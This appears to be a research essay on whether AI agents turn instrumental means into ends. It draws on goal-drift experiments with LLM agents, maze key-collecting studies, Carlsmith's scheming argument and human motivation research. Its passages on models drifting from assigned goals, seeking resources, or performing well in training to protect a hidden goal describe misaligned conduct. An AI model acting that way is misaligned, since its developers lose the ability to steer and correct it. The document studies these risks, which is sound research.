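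In March 2026, Menon and colleagues reported a follow-up that gave newer models an emissions goal first and a profit goal second. The models consistently recognised when to switch, and most drifted little, though Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trouble following the goal they had correctly identified. Drift was more common when a model took over a run that GPT-4o mini had begun. After a first phase of 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within 10 steps of taking over. Most of the others invested new money correctly but did not sell the old stocks. In a simulated emergency room, where agents prioritised patients, most models recovered fully after the same kind of takeover.

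A model that inherits drift from another model's transcript has no history of success with the behaviour it copies. Shah and colleagues found a simpler case in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They gave it ten examples in which it had to ask for the values of two unknown variables before evaluating an expression. When they gave it 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was. Asking had been useful in every example, and the model kept asking when there was nothing to find out, although its weights had not changed.

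Drift from a prompted goal is therefore weak evidence about goals in the weights. Arike and colleagues note that they tested only prompted goals, and they recommend studying goals that models acquire in training. The term "goal drift" can also mislead. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses it whenever a temporary subgoal dominates the overall task, which would include an agent that merely spends too long on one step.

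Arghal, Chen and colleagues come closer to testing what is in the weights in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (February 2026). They gave OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a maze and told it to reach a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs. 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key, but only about 3% of all its moves were non-optimal. In another maze, with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, it picked up the key in 67% of runs.

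Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned associations in training, such as between keys and progress in games. The cause would then be in the weights, but keys would not be an intrinsified goal, because a model can learn from text that players pick up keys without ever having used a key to earn a reward. The system prompt also explained the symbol for a key, so the agent may have treated the key as part of its task.

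Looking inside the model can help distinguish mistakes from signs of another goal. Arghal and colleagues trained a small network to use the model's internal activations to reconstruct where it represented itself and the goal in mazes without keys. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real map were right on the reconstructed one, so those moves look like mistakes about the maze rather than signs of another goal. A similar method might show whether an agent that fetches a useless key represents a door that isn't there.

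It is also harder to check that a means never earned a reward with language models, because developers often train them with a reward function learned from people's choices. According to *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), common methods of this kind fail to separate what people want for its own sake from what they want as a means. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables more, or may have another reason to eat them. If the learned reward function rewards a means directly, an agent that pursues that means is only doing what earns reward.

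### Arguments about what training produces

With so little direct evidence, the case for expecting intrinsified goals in more capable systems rests mostly on general arguments. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) argue that, other things being equal, a policy is more likely to learn a goal that is more consistently correlated with reward. Many real tasks require resources, so training could consistently reinforce the goal of acquiring them. They also suggest that goals with fewer restrictions may be simpler for a network to represent. "Follow instructions" may be simpler than "follow instructions in English", and by the same reasoning "get resources" may be simpler than "get resources when the task needs them".

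Ngo and colleagues treat the resource example as a spurious correlation, and expect training on a wider range of tasks to remove many such correlations. But resources do contribute to success, so a wider range of tasks will weaken a goal of acquiring them only if it includes tasks where acquiring them hurts performance. The keys-and-chests results suggest that training may need a fair number of these tasks. Real training could well include them, since an agent that buys computing power it doesn't need will score worse if the reward accounts for cost.

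In the 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that training would stop changing the goals of a model that deliberately does well in order to protect some other goal. The argument that it would stop is that the model already aims at whatever training rewards, so only its skills need to improve. Carlsmith imagines an altruist who agrees to stack bricks for a million years in return for billions of dollars to give away, while a machine continually adjusts the altruist's brain to make good stacking more likely. Carlsmith finds it plausible that the altruist would come to love stacking bricks, because the habits and tastes that make someone good at a task may not be separate from what they value.

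That would be intrinsification even on the strong reading, since the altruist at first treats bricks purely as a means. Carlsmith also argues, much as Hubinger and colleagues do, that a model saves effort if it simply wants to do the task. But Carlsmith is unsure how large the change would be. For example, an animal-rights activist who worked at a factory farm to raise money might come to enjoy parts of the job and still donate the money. The altruist also never meets a situation in which stacking bricks is a mistake. The shield experiment suggests that a means is most likely to persist when training includes no such situations, and that more varied training could prevent it.

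In the AI 2027 goals forecast, three forecasters give rough probabilities of 50%, 80% and 50% that proxies or instrumentally convergent goals would feature prominently in Agent-3's behaviour. Several kinds of goal can feature prominently at once, so the probabilities for different kinds need not add up to 100%. Besides a drive for resources, the forecast suggests that an AI might develop curiosity or something like boredom. But it notes that such goals are rather specific compared with all the other possible proxies, and that the goals the developers intended would also correlate with reward. The category covers every kind of proxy, including a desire to raise the score counter in a video game, so the figures are upper limits on how likely the forecasters think it is that a means would become a prominent goal in its own right.

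## Judging the comparison with human motives

All the actual cases of intrinsification that Hendrycks and colleagues describe involve people. How well these cases support a prediction about AI depends on whether means really become ends in people and whether the same process could happen in a trained network.

### Allport and his critics

In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, Allport (1937) argued against psychologists who traced every adult motive to a few instincts or the needs of infancy. He accepted that adult motives grow out of earlier ones, but held that they stop depending on them: "Whatever bond remains, is historical, not functional."

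One of Allport's examples is a man who went to sea to earn a living and years later, as a wealthy banker, longs for the sea more than ever. Another is a good workman who cannot bring himself to do a slipshod job, even when careful work loses him money. The workman fits the definition of intrinsification well, because he keeps up the careful work that once brought him security and praise. The sailor is harder to judge. He may love the sea because it once provided his living, or because he found excitement and company there that he would have enjoyed whatever his wages.

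These are everyday stories, and the experiments that Allport cites are mostly about simpler behaviour. Rats kept taking a long path for a while after learning a shorter one. Molluscs that burrowed with the tide kept the same rhythm for several days in a laboratory without tides. The rhythm outlasted its use, but that is no reason to think the molluscs wanted anything new. Functional autonomy is therefore a broader idea than intrinsification, and evidence for it may only be evidence of habit.

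The psychologist William McDougall objected to an earlier version of the idea. He argued that if practising a means can turn it into a motive, the skills people practise most should drive them most strongly, yet people rarely walk or get dressed for the sake of it. Allport replied that a skill is a motive only while it is incomplete. A learner is eager to master driving, but an experienced driver drives to get somewhere. Art, science and love are never finished, so they can motivate people for life. Money would fit this too, since one can always have more. Nothing in the reinforcement learning update corresponds to losing interest after mastery, since a mastered action stays as probable as before.

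In 1940 the philosopher Peter Bertocci asked Allport why not all old mechanisms become self-sufficient drives. *The Role of Self-Experience in Personality Theory* (Connelly, 1973) follows their debate, which lasted until Allport's death in 1967. Allport answered that a motive may be independent of its origins but never of the ego, roughly the person's whole system of motives. He later distinguished routines and addictions, which keep themselves going for a time, from interests and values that belong to a person's self-image. But he admitted that no simple test shows whether a motive has become autonomous, and Connelly notes that Allport had great difficulty explaining how the change happens. The 2023 account of intrinsification does not answer Bertocci's question either.

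### Conditioned reinforcement

Conditioning might explain some of the same cases without any new ends. In conditioned reinforcement, something that an animal has learned to associate with a reward such as food comes to maintain behaviour on its own. *Applied behavior analysis and the zoo* gives an example from the psychologist B. F. Skinner, in which a clicking sound that had previously been paired with food reinforced lever pressing when no food came.

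The closest animal counterpart to money is the token. In experiments by Wolfe and Cowles in the 1930s, chimpanzees earned coin-like tokens that they could exchange for food, according to *Token Reinforcement*, an article from ABAI, an association of behaviour analysts. Brosnan and de Waal (2005) cite both studies as showing that chimpanzees can respond to a token much as they do to food. But a chimpanzee that works for exchangeable tokens may value them only for what they buy, as a person may value wages. To show that the token had become an end, an experimenter would have to stop the exchange permanently, let the chimpanzee discover this, and see whether it still worked for tokens.

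Learned responses to signals of reward usually weaken when the reward stops. In *The Orbitofrontal Cortex Underlies Consolidation of Pavlovian Anticipatory Arousal Responses*, macaques' pupils had learned to widen at a signal that preceded a reward. By the second session without rewards, the signal had no more effect than one that had never led to a reward. In people, the fading is often incomplete. *Learned Overeating* describes studies in which a food cue still aroused some desire to eat, even after the experimenters had explained that no food would follow. Drug cravings can also return after fading, either with time or when the person is exposed to the drug again, according to *Minding the Gap*, which is about treating addiction.

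So a learned desire can outlast the belief that justified it. However, the people in these studies wanted the food or the drug, not the cue. Someone who longs for crisps when a favourite programme comes on has not made watching television an end. The studies make it more plausible that an agent could keep some desire for a means after it stopped being useful, but they don't show a means becoming an end.

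Allport knew that conditioned responses fade. He also thought that conditioning does not explain why a motive, once aroused, overcomes obstacles and suppresses distractions. This is a good reason to test for flexible pursuit, because a click that keeps a rat pressing a lever may not make the rat search for clicks elsewhere.

### Habit and outdated values

Psychologists have a standard test for whether an animal acts for the sake of an outcome. They make the outcome unattractive and see whether the animal still works for it. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes an experiment by Adams and Dickinson (1981) in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar pellets. The experimenters then gave some of the rats an injection that made them ill after eating the pellets. Other rats also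 became ill, but not in connection with the pellets. When both groups could press the lever again, but no pellets came out, the rats that had learned to dislike the pellets pressed less.

No pellets came out, so the rats could not learn anything new about them by pressing, and those that pressed less must have been using what they already knew about the lever and the pellets. An animal that presses just as much, even though it would refuse the food, could be acting out of habit or could have come to value pressing for its own sake. The test can therefore show whether an animal is pressing to get the food, but it cannot distinguish habit from intrinsification.

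Balleine and colleagues found a further complication when they required sixteen thirsty rats to press a lever and then pull a chain, or the reverse, to get sugar solution. Half received the illness-inducing injection immediately after the session and the other half six hours later, too late to connect the illness with the sugar. In the next day's test, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less than the others did, but the first action just as often.

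In a second experiment, some of the rats tasted the sugar again before the test, and these rats also performed the earlier action less. The action apparently still depended on the sugar's value, but that value was outdated until the rats tasted the sugar and found that they no longer liked it. An AI system that keeps pursuing a useless means could similarly be relying on an outdated value.

Practice also does not always make behaviour independent of reward. In *A Mobile Phone App for the Generation and Characterization of Motor Habits*, people practised movement sequences for 21 days and made significantly more errors once the app stopped giving them rewarding feedback.

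### Money and the brain

Hendrycks and colleagues say that receiving money can activate the reward system in adults' brains in the same way as pleasant tastes and smells. They cite a 1997 experiment on monetary reward and a review of the orbitofrontal cortex, a brain region involved in reward. They cite Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire*, a book in the philosophy of mind, for the idea that money causes this response because it is associated with purchases.

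We would expect people to respond to money if they valued it for its own sake, but also if they valued it only for what it buys, because receiving money means they can buy more later. The evidence is therefore compatible with intrinsification but does not favour it much over the simpler explanation. A more informative experiment would give people money that they knew they could never spend, save or give away, and compare their responses to it and to ordinary money. Even a response to the useless money could be a conditioned reaction that had not yet faded, so the experimenter would also need to test whether people made sacrifices to get it.

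### What carries over to reinforcement learning

One part of the comparison holds up well. Brains and reinforcement learning algorithms both strengthen behaviour that comes before a reward, so a useful means can gain strength without earning a reward itself. The resemblance is closest in actor-critic methods, which train two components. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a network that learns to predict the return from each situation. In a simple version, the credit for an action is

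$$\delta_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where $V(s)$ is the critic's prediction for situation $s$. This credit takes the place of the full return in the policy's update. Suppose that an agent needs a key to open a chest, and that the critic predicts 0.4 before the agent picks up the key and 0.9 afterwards. With a discount of 0.9 and no immediate reward, picking up the key earns

$$\delta_t = 0 + 0.9 \times 0.9 - 0.4 = 0.41$$

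The agent gets this credit before it opens a chest, much as Skinner's rats pressed a lever for a click without food. As with the basic update, the credit would disappear if keys stopped opening chests, but the agent might still take keys out of habit.

Langosco and colleagues found that an agent's goal can differ from what its critic rates highly. They studied the agent that had learned to run to the end of a level instead of going to the coin. They compared its critic's predictions on 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a visible coin. The predictions were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

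They then changed the game so that the agent could pass through the wall at the end. The critic's prediction was highest just before the wall, where the coin had usually been. An agent guided by the critic's predictions should have stopped there or come back, but this one kept going through the wall all 114 times it reached it. The policy had learned to move right, even though the critic had learned to assign a high value to being at the wall.

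The end of the level was never a means to the coin, so this experiment doesn't test intrinsification. But it does weaken the inference from valuing something to pursuing it. In the story about money, the learned response to money is supposed to explain why people seek more of it. In an actor-critic system, the critic influences the policy only through training and isn't used to choose actions. If a critic gave keys a high value even in rooms without chests, that would be a reason to test the policy for a desire for keys, but not evidence that it had one. The critic's high value for the wall was also a reasonable forecast during training, when reaching the wall meant reaching the coin. Neither network learned anything during the test, so the critic had no chance to correct this forecast, whereas the rats could correct theirs when they tasted the sugar again.

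People also have more than one source of reward. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that people may be born with desires for food, warmth and human contact. Someone who takes a job for the money may also enjoy the company, and this could keep them attached to the job after they stop needing the pay. An agent rewarded only for opening chests has no second reward that keys could bring. Some human cases that look like a means becoming an end may depend on these additional rewards. We can learn little about such an agent from them, but they are more relevant to systems trained with several rewards.

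### Motives after training

Most policies receive no reward signal after deployment, and their weights usually stay fixed. The process that Hendrycks and colleagues describe in people therefore has no counterpart while such a system is deployed. If developers resume training the system on its behavior in deployment, the human comparison becomes more apt, because new experience could again strengthen or weaken a motive.

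Persistence is also weaker evidence of an intrinsic motive when an agent's weights are fixed. The banker's longing for the sea is striking because it could have faded over the years. An agent with fixed weights cannot unlearn anything in this way, so it may collect its thousandth useless key simply because the same weights led it to collect the first. Counting repetitions therefore adds far less evidence than testing whether the agent still pursues the key when the usual route is blocked or when it must give up more to get it.

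The devaluation test is difficult to carry over for the same reason. An experimenter can make a rat dislike sugar without involving the lever. A game-playing policy with fixed weights cannot learn that chests are now worthless unless its observations include information about their value. Training it on a new reward would teach it this, but could also change the motive being tested. Researchers can more easily remove the link between the means and the end, for example by leaving the chest open. They can also tell a language model that the end no longer matters, but the model may take this as an instruction and obediently stop pursuing the means.

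### Motives copied from human text

Language models can also acquire what looks like an intrinsified goal by copying people. Before any reinforcement learning, they learn to predict enormous amounts of text by people, many of whom want money or power and some of whom want them for their own sake. A model could learn to speak and act as if money were desirable in itself without ever having used money to get anything. The change from means to end would have happened in some of the people who wrote the text. Hendrycks and colleagues give an example of how quickly a system can pick up attitudes from the people it learns from. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter bot that learned from its conversations, and within 24 hours it was writing hateful tweets.

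Imitation may also explain why the language model studied by Arghal and colleagues picked up useless keys. It would not explain why the game-playing agents studied by Langosco and colleagues did the same, because those agents learned from images and rewards, without any human text.

To tell imitation from intrinsification, researchers could test a language model before reinforcement learning and then train two copies of it on similar tasks, with money helping only one copy succeed. The test would be whether a model accepts a worse result to hold money it cannot use. If the original model and both copies did, the likely cause would be the text the model learned from before reinforcement learning. If only the copy that money had helped did, and an earlier version of that copy did not, imitation would be a poor explanation. The result would still not show how the change happened, since reinforcement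 learning could have brought out a tendency already learned from the text.
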